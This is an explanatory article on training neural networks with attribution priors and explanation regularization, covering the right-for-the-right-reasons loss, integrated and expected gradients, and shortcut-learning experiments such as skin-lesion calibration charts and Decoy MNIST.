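# Training models with attribution priors and explanation regularization

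## What does it mean to train a model on its own explanations?

Attribution priors and explanation regularization train a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, on its explanations as well as its predictions. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its predictions match the labels in a dataset. During training, these methods also compute an explanation of the model's predictions, which scores each part of the input by its estimated contribution. An extra term in the training loss penalizes high scores in the wrong places, such as the background of a photograph. Researchers have applied such terms to images, medical records, gene-expression data and text, most often to stop a classifier from relying on features that happen to predict the label in the training data but will fail to predict it later.

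Skin-cancer classification is a standard example. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of skin lesion photographs, which many groups use to train classifiers to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. Of the benign images, 8,973 (46%) contain an elliptical coloured patch (a colour calibration chart), while none of the malignant images do. The patch has nothing to do with cancer, but a classifier that labels every image with a patch as benign is always right about those images in this archive.

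Ordinary training does nothing to discourage that rule, because the loss only compares predictions with labels and the model can use any feature that lowers it. The usual safeguard is a test set, which is data that developers hold back to measure accuracy. Nauta and colleagues held back a random 20% of their images, which is common practice, but a random split leaves patches in roughly the same proportions in both sets. The rule therefore works as well on the test images as on the training images, and it raises the test score. Suppose a classifier judges 80% of lesions correctly from the skin alone and calls every image with a patch benign. On the test set, it correctly identifies about 89% of the benign lesions instead of 80% and still catches 80% of the cancers, so it looks better than a classifier that uses only the skin. In a clinic whose staff photograph every lesion beside a calibration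 chart, it would miss every cancer.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, also warn that accuracy on a validation set, the held-back data used to tune a model's settings, is a poor guide when that set shares the misleading pattern. They built a dataset called Decoy MNIST to show the problem. It consists of images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. On the digits without squares, the same network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. The drop is visible only because the experimenters knew about the squares and deliberately broke the pattern in the test images.

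The problem is more generally called underspecification. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that two features that reduce the loss equally well are equally good choices from the standpoint of training. If every landbird in a training set appears against land and every waterbird against water, a classifier of backgrounds fits the labels exactly as well as a classifier of birds.

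Accurate records can also contain misleading patterns. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells the case of a model for pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with lower risk. The pattern arose because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective. Using the model to decide who needed care would have put those patients in danger. More records from the same hospitals would only have reinforced the pattern. The information that it is misleading has to come from somewhere other than the labels, and an explanation penalty is one way to supply it.

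### The terms

A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The coloured patch is one.

A *feature attribution* is a number that a given method assigns to an input feature to represent how much that feature contributed to one prediction. For one photograph, a method might assign 0.5 to the patch and 0.1 to the border of the lesion. Another method may assign different numbers for the same photograph and model.

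The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature at a given input. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the predicted probability of cancer by 0.002, the input gradient for that pixel is about 0.2.

A *mask* marks, for each example, the input features that should not matter (or, in some methods, those that should). For a skin photograph, it could be a grid of the same size, with a 1 on every pixel of the patch and a 0 everywhere else.

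*Reliance* is how much the model's output changes when somebody changes a feature, regardless of the attribution the feature receives. If painting skin over the patch lowers the predicted probability of "benign" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model's reliance on the patch in that image is 0.3. Nauta and colleagues measured reliance this way on VGG16, a standard image network. They used an image-completion model to replace patches with artificial skin in benign images, pasted patches into malignant images, and compared the classifier's outputs before and after. The pasted patches caused a significant increase in misdiagnoses.

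A model can also represent information without relying on it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening model, which may encode an applicant's gender in its internal activity even though gender does not affect the score.

### The general objective

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, write the whole family of methods as one minimization over the model's parameters θ:

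L(θ; X, y) + λ · Ω(Φ(θ, X))

L is the ordinary loss on the inputs X and labels y. Φ(θ, X) is a table of attributions, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The function Ω reduces that table to a single number that grows as the attributions depart from what the developer believes they should be. The penalty strength λ sets how much that number counts relative to the ordinary loss. Φ can be any attribution method and Ω any function of its results, as long as the whole expression is differentiable with respect to θ.

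A mask A marks the features that should not matter. The penalty Ω is the sum of (A · φ)² over all examples and features, where φ is a feature's attribution for an example. Unmarked features add nothing, and squaring makes positive and negative attributions count alike.

Suppose one setting of the parameters uses the patch, with an ordinary loss of 0.20 and an attribution of 0.6 to the patch. Another reads the lesion, with an ordinary loss of 0.30 and an attribution of 0.05 to the patch. Without a penalty, the patch-using parameters have the lower loss. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.56 and about 0.30, so the lesion-reading parameters have the lower loss. The order reverses near λ = 0.28, because below that value using the patch reduces the ordinary loss by more than it increases the penalty. In the bird example, where both features fit the labels equally well, any λ above zero would in principle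 break the tie. The skin data are harder because the penalty has to outweigh a real gain in training accuracy. Fel and colleagues note that a finite λ need not enforce the intended constraint exactly.

The prior that few features should matter needs no mask, because it concerns the shape of the attributions and doesn't specify which features should matter. Erion and colleagues express it with the Gini coefficient, which is also used to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when all features have equal attributions and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has nearly all the attribution. Their Ω is minus twice the coefficient, so more unequal attributions give a lower loss. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the entropy of SHAP attributions for the same purpose. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory.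 Four features with equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of about 0.24 bits.

Erion and colleagues average the size of each feature's attribution over the dataset before they compute the coefficient, which favours a model that uses the same few features for every patient. The entropy penalty works on each prediction separately, so it allows a model to use a different few features for each patient.

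The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a belief held before seeing the data. If the ordinary loss is a negative log-likelihood, adding λΩ to it is the same as multiplying the likelihood by exp(−λΩ). A squared penalty then corresponds to a belief that the marked attributions follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a larger λ makes the curve narrower.

### Where the idea came from

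Researchers penalized input derivatives long before they described them as explanations. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) added a penalty on these derivatives to the loss so that small changes in the input would not change the network's outputs. Training then has to differentiate a loss that contains a gradient, which takes a second backward pass through the network. The penalty treats all inputs alike, so it cannot use a person's knowledge of which inputs are misleading.

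In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight rationales, the words and phrases that justified a film review's positive or negative label. For each rationale, they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin between two classes, to classify the original more confidently than the copy. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy on held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Three of four annotators took only about twice as long to label a review when they also marked rationales.

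Because the classifier was linear, its score is a weighted sum over the words present, so the difference in score between the original and the copy equals the summed contributions of the missing words. The natural attribution and the reliance are therefore the same number, and constraining one constrains the other. This equality does not generally hold for neural networks.

Ross and colleagues combined the two lines in 2017 with a loss that penalizes a neural network's input gradients wherever a mask marks a feature as irrelevant. A mask of all ones penalizes every input gradient, which recovers the general smoothing that Drucker and Le Cun intended. Ross's thesis a year later used the broader name "explanation regularization" for training a model jointly to predict correctly and to explain its predictions well. Erion and colleagues introduced the term "attribution prior", counted the 2017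 loss as the first instance, and extended the idea to beliefs that need no target value for any single feature.

The networks in the 2017 experiments had hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Fel and colleagues now apply a squared attribution penalty inside models of up to 32 billion parameters. They penalize attributions to directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts, such as the background of a photograph, whereas the earlier work penalized attributions to pixels or words.

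### What the penalty acts on

The objective contains attributions, Φ, but not reliance, which is what the developer of a skin-cancer classifier cares about. Ross and colleagues explicitly make the link between the two conditional: *if* explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining them to fit domain knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), who set the target attribution of the skin-image patches to zero in *Interpretations are Useful*, also assume a truthful explanation method. The condition still applies in newer work. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) makes the validity of the training signal depend critically on faithfulness, and warns that two attribution maps can agree even when the predictions behind them don't rest on corresponding evidence.

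Researchers disagree about how far the condition holds for input gradients. Ross and colleagues call them "necessarily faithful to the model". Erion and colleagues object that a feature with small gradients may still affect the output strongly, and that penalties on gradients alone often fail to change a model's underlying decision-making. Both have a point, because a derivative is exact at a given input but describes only tiny changes around it. It may not predict the effect of a large change, such as deleting a calibration chart from a photograph.

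An attribution method also has to be more reliable when it is used in the loss than when it is used to inspect a finished model. A method might track reliance well in models that were not trained against it. Once its results enter the loss, training moves towards parameters that make the penalized attributions small. Some of those parameters stop the model from using the patch, but others may leave it using the patch as before while the method assigns the patch almost no attribution. In the skin data, using the patch lowers the ordinary loss, so parameters that keep it in use and shrink only its attribution keep that benefit and avoid the penalty. If gradient descent can reach such parameters, the total loss favours them over parameters that make the model rely on the lesion. Fel and colleagues caution that their own objective specifies what training optimizes for, which is not necessarily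 what happens inside the model.

A small penalty at the end of training is therefore compatible with either outcome, as is a heat map that has moved from the patch to the lesion. Telling the two outcomes apart requires changing the feature itself, as Nauta and colleagues did by painting patches out and pasting them in, and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

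## How does the right-for-the-right-reasons loss work?

The 2017 loss is a direct instance of the general objective. Ross and colleagues chose the input gradient as the attribution and zero as its target wherever a mask marks a feature as irrelevant. With examples numbered by n, features by j and classes by k, training minimizes:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

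Here ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Aₙⱼ is the mask's entry for feature j of example n, which is 1 if the feature should not affect the prediction.

### The three terms

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Because yₙₖ is zero for every wrong class, each example adds only the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

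The second term, the explanation penalty, squares the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to each feature marked irrelevant. In 2017, Ross and colleagues described it as a penalty on how much the prediction changes when such a feature changes, which is accurate for very small changes in the feature.

The third term is weight decay, the sum of the squared parameters. Developers routinely use it to keep parameters small and the output smooth, and it treats all features alike. Ross and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001. In most experiments they set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

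Input gradients suit the second term partly because they are fast to compute. The main alternative in 2017 was LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's predictions on many altered copies of one input. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one Decoy MNIST image, while an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. One pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would therefore take about 26 hours with LIME and under three seconds with gradients, and training makes many passes.

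### Why the penalty differentiates summed log probabilities

The penalty needs a single number to differentiate, but a network with K classes outputs K probabilities. Ross and colleagues used the sum of the logarithms of all K probabilities. They report that log probabilities worked best in practice, and that the sum gave slightly more stable results than the log probability of the predicted class alone. They suspect the difference comes from discontinuities near the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches.

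With its sign reversed, the sum equals K times the cross-entropy between a uniform guess, which gives every class the probability 1/K, and the network's prediction. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore call this kind of penalty "certainty sensitivity". It penalizes the network when a marked feature makes its prediction more or less certain, whichever class the feature favours.

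The derivative also shows that the penalty is zero when the network assigns every class the same probability. Let zₖ be the raw score for class k, which the network's final step (the softmax) turns into a probability. With K classes, the summed log probabilities equal Σₖ zₖ − K · log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Their derivative with respect to a feature is K times the difference between the plain average of the scores' derivatives and the average weighted by the predicted probabilities. When those probabilities are all equal, the two averages are the same, so the derivative is zero.

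For example, a logistic classifier with one input feature x assigns class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−(wx + b))), where w is the weight on x. With respect to x, the derivative of log p is (1 − p)w and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −pw, so the derivative of their sum is (1 − 2p)w. The derivative of p itself is p(1 − p)w. The table gives the squares of these derivatives for w = 2, assuming that class 1 is correct.

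| Probability p of the correct class | Summed log probabilities | Log probability of the correct class | Probability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 3.84 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The weight on the feature is the same in every row, but the two penalties move in opposite directions as confidence grows. A penalty on the gradient of p is largest at p = 0.5 and almost disappears once the classifier is confident. This makes it poorly suited to removing shortcuts, because a good shortcut makes a network confident on nearly all its training examples. The network could reduce the penalty by becoming even more confident, which the cross-entropy loss already encourages. The penalty on the summed logs approaches w² = 4 as confidence grows, so a confident network can lower it only by reducing the weight or becoming less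 confident. However, this penalty is zero at p = 0.5, however large the weight, because a small step in either direction makes the classifier more certain by the same amount, so the slope of certainty there is zero.

The middle column corresponds to the modern form of double backpropagation, the 1992 method, with a cross-entropy loss. Its penalty also shrinks as the network fits the labels. Ross and Doshi-Velez preferred it for a different purpose, making networks resistant to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors), because it gave the best robustness in their tests. For the 2017 loss, the choice seems to have mattered less than readers might expect from the table, since Ross and colleagues found the summed logs and the log of the predicted class comparable overall.

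Later descriptions of the loss do not always keep this detail. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) write the penalty using the gradient of the model's output f instead of the gradient of the summed logs. If f is a probability, that formula gives the last column of the table, and an implementation based on it would apply only a small penalty when predictions are confident.

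A second example shows how the three terms interact. Suppose a logistic classifier has two features, a real one and a shortcut, which both equal +1 for every example of class 1 and −1 for every example of class 0. A classifier with a weight of 1 on each feature gives scores of +2 and −2. A second classifier, with a weight of 2 on the real feature and 0 on the shortcut, gives the same scores and therefore has the same cross-entropy. Weight decay favours the first classifier, which uses the shortcut, because 1² + 1² is smaller than 2² + 0². With the shortcut marked, the explanation penalty is about 0.58 per example for the first classifier and zero for the second. At λ₁ = 1,000 and λ₂ = 0.0001, the explanation penalty adds about 580 per example to the first classifier's loss, while its weight decay term is only 0.0002 lower than the second's.

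### Why the mask marks irrelevant features

If we know which features matter, the loss could require large gradients on the relevant features or small gradients on the irrelevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose the second option because the gradient on an irrelevant feature should be zero for every input, while nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be. In many models, it should be small for inputs far from the decision boundary. For example, slightly darkening one pixel of an unmistakable melanoma should not change the diagnosis, and a penalty that required a large gradient there would make the classifier needlessly unstable.

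Each example has its own row in the mask because, in a nonlinear model, a feature may matter only in some contexts. A single list of irrelevant features for the whole dataset could not reflect this. In skin images, for example, a calibration chart can lie anywhere, so a list that covered every possible position would mark most of the pixels as irrelevant, including those that show the lesion in other images.

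The mask is also a soft constraint, because the network still receives the marked features and the loss only penalizes sensitivity to them. Ross and colleagues considered deleting the marked features or forbidding their use, but decided against it because even masks drawn by people can be imprecise. If an annotator's outline of a chart cuts across the edge of a lesion, a soft penalty lets the network keep using that edge if doing so lowers the cross-entropy enough. It also lets the network keep using a shortcut under the same condition. Another option was to simulate changes to the irrelevant features during training, but someone would have to decide which changes are realistic in each domain. Penalizing the derivative avoids that decision.

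Examples without a mask have a row of zeros and add nothing to the penalty, so a developer can annotate part of a dataset and train on all of it.

### Toy Color: choosing between two rules

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on datasets that a network can classify by more than one rule, to see whether masks could determine which rule it learned. All the experiments used the same small network.

The simplest dataset, Toy Color, contains 5 × 5 pixel images in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row have different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify every image from the corners alone or from the top row alone. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule regardless of its random starting parameters.

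When the masks marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule. The switch required masks on roughly 1,000 images, about 5% of the dataset. If every minibatch (the small group of examples used for each parameter update) included some masked images, 50 masked images, or about 0.2%, were enough. The network used a mixture of both rules across a wide range of intermediate settings.

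The evidence for this switch comes from the network's gradients, because both rules classify the test images correctly and accuracy therefore can't show which one the network uses. For 1,000 test images, Ross and colleagues took the gradient components at least 67% as large as the biggest one and calculated what share fell in the corners and what share in the top row. The two shares almost always added up to 1. But the penalty directly shrinks the gradients in the corners, so the largest gradients would probably have moved to the top row even if the network still used the corners to some extent. Testing the network on images that satisfy one rule and break the other would show whether it did.

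Masks also reduced the amount of training data needed on Toy Color. With a mask on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. This mask identifies the 4 of the 25 pixels the network should use, which is most of what it would otherwise have to learn from data. Masks on the top-middle pixels, or on everything except those pixels, also consistently improved accuracy.

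Masking only the corners reduced accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the remaining rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can all differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4. A correct mask can therefore increase the amount of data a network needs if it rules out an easier rule and leaves a harder one.

### Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST: changing the shortcut

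The other two datasets allow a behavioural test, because the experimenters changed the shortcut at test time and measured accuracy.

To build Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues combined a dataset of four measurements per iris flower with one of 30 measurements per breast tumour. They paired each of the two tumour classes with a different iris species, which produced 100 examples with 34 features. The flower measurements therefore predict the tumour class, although they have no medical connection to it. The network reached 92% accuracy on average, and 81% when the experimenters removed the four flower features from the test set. When they masked those features during training, accuracy was almost exactly the same whether or not the test set included them.

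The dataset is tiny, with about 33 examples in each test set, so one prediction changes the accuracy by three percentage points. The reported figures are averages over 350 random splits into training and test data.

Iris-Cancer also provided a check on the attributions. The fall from 92% to 81% shows that the unpenalized network relied on the flower features. Its input gradients were large on those features, whereas LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. At least in this small network, input gradients showed what the network relied on better than LIME did, even though LIME takes more computation.

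Decoy MNIST, which adds a grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each digit image, gave a similar result. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a zero comes with a white square and a nine with a nearly black one. In the test images the shade is random, so a network that used only the square would score about 10%, the same as guessing. The unpenalized network scored 55%, which means it used both the square and the digit, and its gradients were concentrated on the square. Ross and colleagues attribute this partial success to the two rules being closer in difficulty than one might expect, because the decoy rule is not simple and reading the digits is not very complex. With masks marking the squares for the penalty, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same network's level on ordinary MNIST.

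These two results are the strongest evidence in the 2017 work because they do not depend on any attribution. A network that still used the squares despite having small gradients there would have kept making mistakes when the shades became random. In his thesis, Ross concludes that gradient regularization "actually changes why our model makes predictions", and the accuracy figures support this for these networks and datasets. They do not show how much reliance remained, because accuracy changes only when the predicted class does, and a square could move a probability from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing the class.

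The conditions also favoured the method. The experimenters added the shortcuts themselves, so they could mark every one exactly. A square covers 16 of an image's 784 pixels and rarely overlaps the digit, so the network lost almost no information about the digit when it stopped using the marked pixels.

### Where the input gradient is a weak signal

Ross and colleagues note that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, so they capture a feature's importance less well than some other methods do. Differentiating log probabilities helps when the cause is probabilities flattening near 0 and 1, as the table showed, but not when the network is flat for other reasons. For example, many networks contain units that output zero over a range of inputs, and a shortcut that acts through such a unit has no gradient through it until the input leaves that range.

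The other limit is that the people who draw the masks may find it hard to decide whether a single pixel, or a single coordinate in a word's numerical representation, should matter, because it usually has no meaning of its own. The 2017 experiments avoided this difficulty because their shortcuts were whole columns of a table or squares in known positions. Ross and colleagues opened their conference talk with an example that is much harder to annotate, a classifier of huskies and wolves that actually detects snow. Someone would have to outline the snow in each photograph, including the snow between the animal's legs.

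Ghitu and colleagues also object that, in a strongly nonlinear network, an imperceptible change to the irrelevant features can alter the gradient drastically, so a small gradient at a training example is weak evidence of a small gradient nearby. In their second-order approximation, changing the marked features by ε changes the output by roughly the gradient times ε plus half the curvature times ε². The 2017 penalty acts only on the gradient term, and only at the training examples. Ghitu and colleagues argue that the loss therefore depends on heavy weight decay to keep the curvature low, which also hampers learning from the features that should matter. Their alternative penalizes the largest masked gradient within a neighbourhood of each training example.

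The original experiments succeeded with a λ₂ of only 0.0001, so heavy weight decay cannot explain those results. The objection is more likely to apply to larger networks, because the functions they learn can curve more sharply between training examples.

A more recent behavioural test with larger networks found much smaller gains. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The shortcut was a coloured square in one corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, and a pretrained vision transformer, then assigned the shortcuts at random in the test images. They tried two penalties on the input gradient, one of which, much like the 2017 loss, penalizes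 attribution outside the clothing. The penalties raised accuracy on the test images by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, even though the researchers chose λ for each setting by its accuracy on those images. The penalties also raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average.

Some of the difference from Decoy MNIST comes from the design. The averages include weak shortcuts, which left little to correct, and the colour-cast shortcut also covers the clothing, so no mask can isolate it. But the corner-square shortcut is close to the 2017 set-up, and there too the most reliable improvement came from masking out everything except the clothing in the training images, which does not use attributions.

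## What changes when the penalty uses integrated or expected gradients?

Training can shrink the input gradient on a marked feature by making the model use the feature less. It can also shrink the gradient by steepening the model's response until the input lies where the output has leveled off, which is called saturation. Integrated gradients and expected gradients measure the whole rise in the output, including the part before it leveled off, so they still detect the feature's effect when the response is saturated.

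### How a gradient penalty can reward saturation

The problem appears even in a single unit, such as f(x) = tanh(wx), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At w = 2, the gradient at x = 0.5 is 0.84, and moving x from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 0.76. At w = 4, the gradient at x = 0.5 is only 0.28, but the same move raises the output by 0.96. Increasing w from 2 to 4 therefore reduces a penalty on the squared gradient from 0.71 to 0.08, even though the unit relies more on x.

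The squared gradient peaks near w = 1.54. Gradient descent on this penalty lowers w when w starts below that value, as the developer intended, but raises w when it starts above. Weight decay would not prevent this at the settings Ross and colleagues used in 2017 (λ₁ = 1,000 and λ₂ = 0.0001), because at w = 2 the penalty pushes w up about 900,000 times as hard as weight decay pulls it down.

The example shows that a network can evade the penalty by saturating, but not that this usually happens in training. The 2017 penalty restored test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, so the network trained with it cannot still have relied much on the grey squares.

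Large networks do saturate, however. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a black image brightens into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises while the image is still very dark and then barely changes, so gradients at the full photograph reveal little about the pixels that raised the score.

### Integrated gradients count the whole rise

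Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to explain the predictions of finished models. The method compares the input x with a reference input x′, which stands for the absence of information. For images they suggest a black image. The attribution to feature i is:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes between the two. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points.

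Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the input gradient at x = 2 is zero. On the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

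The match follows from completeness, the property that integrated gradients' attributions to all features add up to f(x) − f(x′). By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line from x′ to x is the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's change from x′ to x. Integrating the rate gives the total change in output, and integrating each term of the sum gives that feature's attribution.

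For the tanh unit with a reference of zero, the attribution is therefore 0.76 at w = 2 and 0.96 at w = 4, and gradient descent on the squared attribution lowers w from any positive starting value. The same holds for a predicted probability that flattens near 1, because integrated gradients from a neutral reference still divide the full rise, say from 0.5 to 0.99, among the input features.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and this limit matters for training. When the input and the reference differ in many features, an individual feature can get an attribution of zero even though the model uses it. If only one feature differs, its attribution equals the model's reliance on that change.

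Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms under which the method is unique. A penalty depends much more on completeness than on uniqueness, and completeness holds whether or not any other method has the same properties.

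### Expected gradients: a random reference and a random position

Integrated gradients are awkward to use in a loss. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of its correct value, and a penalty would repeat that work for every example at every training step. The method also requires choosing a reference input.

The method that Erion and colleagues designed for training, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many references and writes the result as a single expectation:

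EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Expected gradients averages over references x′ drawn from a distribution, normally the training set, and over positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To produce one sample, a program picks another training example x′, picks a random point on the line between x′ and x, evaluates the gradient there, and multiplies it by x − x′. The attributions sum to the output for x minus the average output over the references, which is an averaged form of completeness.

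Erion and colleagues reduce data loading by taking the references from the current minibatch. They shift the batch by one position so that each example serves as the reference for its neighbour. With one sample per example, every training example serves as a reference once in each pass through the data.

A single sample gives a poor estimate of the attribution for one prediction. For the tanh unit at w = 4 and a reference of zero, one sample can range from 2.0 (at α = 0) to 0.14 (at α = 1), while the true attribution is 0.96. On synthetic data, Erion and colleagues found that attributions settled after 100 to 200 samples. Work on larger models uses more samples. For questions from the medical dataset MedQA, *XU-RS* (2026) averages 512 samples for SmolLM3-3B, and 1,024 samples for each of three sets of references for Llama-2-7B.

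Training needs far fewer samples because nobody reads the individual attributions. Ordinary training already estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of examples, and the errors largely cancel over thousands of small steps. One sample of expected gradients is likewise correct on average. The parameters move only slightly between steps, so successive samples estimate nearly the same attributions, and the accumulated update reflects their average. In the 2021 journal version, Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels and their co-authors conclude that one sample per batch "suffices to regularize the explanations".

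### What a squared penalty adds when it uses one sample

The averaging argument needs a correction when the penalty squares the attributions, as it does when a mask sets their target to zero. Write g for the one-sample estimate of a feature's attribution and φ for the exact value. The average of g is φ, but the average of g² is larger:

E[g²] = φ² + Var(g)

Training on one sample therefore minimizes the squared attribution plus Var(g), the variance of the one-sample estimate. Averaging k independent samples before squaring reduces the extra term to Var(g)/k, so increasing k changes the quantity being penalized as well as making the estimate more precise.

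The variance is large when the gradient differs from point to point along the line. Consider f(x) = 4x(1 − x) with an input of 1 and a reference of 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and falls back to 0, while the gradient goes from 4 to −4. Integrated gradients give zero because the rise and the fall cancel, so the exact penalty is also zero and doesn't flatten the hump. The one-sample penalty averages 16/3, or about 5.3, because each sample is squared before positive and negative values can cancel. Averaging 100 samples before squaring would reduce it to about 0.05.

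The tanh unit's gradient never changes sign, so the extra term only makes the penalty stricter. The table gives each penalty at x = 0.5, and the last two columns use a reference of zero.

| w | Rise in output from x = 0 to x = 0.5 | Squared input gradient | Squared integrated gradients | One-sample squared penalty, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
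| 4 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 1.33 |

Random references also add variance. In a linear model with weight w on a feature, the exact expected gradient is w times the difference between the feature's value and its average over the references. A patient with exactly average blood pressure therefore gets an attribution of zero for blood pressure, whatever the weight. The one-sample penalty is still positive for that patient, because almost every individual reference has a different blood pressure. Averaged over a whole dataset, the one-sample penalty in this linear case is exactly twice the penalty on the exact attribution, which has the same effect as doubling λ.

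The extra term helps when the developer wants the model to ignore a feature completely. Such a feature should have a gradient of zero everywhere, so any variation in the gradient along the line is a sign that the model uses the feature. A developer who wants the exact squared attribution could multiply two independent one-sample estimates instead of squaring one, because their product averages to φ². This requires a second gradient evaluation and loses the protection against cancellation.

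The extra term is less desirable when the prior concerns the pattern of attributions. A prior that few features should matter depends on the difference between small and large attributions. If a feature's gradients nearly cancel, its exact attribution is close to zero, but the absolute value of a single sample usually isn't, so the feature looks more important than it is. Erion and colleagues used one sample for images, 10 for gene expression and 100 for health records, where the prior was sparsity. Their single-sample experiments therefore do not show that one sample is enough for every prior.

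### The evidence that these attributions are better

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random scores on 18 benchmarks. The data had 60 features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label was a linear function of the features. They trained models on 900 examples and tested the attributions on 100, using 200 samples to compute each expected-gradients attribution.

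Each benchmark ranks the features by attribution, masks them progressively in that order and tracks the effect on the model's output. In "keep positive", for example, masking starts with the features that supposedly raise the output least. If the ranking is right, the output stays high for longest, so the area under the curve is large. The 18 benchmarks combine two masking orders, three ways of ranking (by positive, negative or absolute effect) and three ways of filling in masked values.

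Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 benchmarks, but the margins were small, with the largest about 7%. On the "keep positive" benchmark with masked features replaced by averages, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and random scores 0.03. On a second dataset with independent features, expected gradients came first or tied for first on all 18.

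The reported p-value of 0.000072 is the chance of at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses. This calculation treats the benchmarks as independent, but they all use the same data and overlap heavily in design, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Erion and colleagues tested their own method on benchmarks that three of the five researchers had helped to create.

The gap between these two methods and plain gradients is much larger, but saturation is probably not the main reason. In a nearly linear model, a feature with a positive weight raises the output when its value is above average and lowers it when its value is below. The plain gradient reflects only the weight, so it is about the same in both cases, and it scores about as badly as chance on the 12 benchmarks that depend on the direction of the effect. On the six that use absolute size, plain gradients scored between 0.62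 and 0.89, against 0.88 to 0.92 for expected gradients. These six are more relevant to a penalty that pushes a masked feature's attribution to zero, because direction makes no difference to such a penalty.

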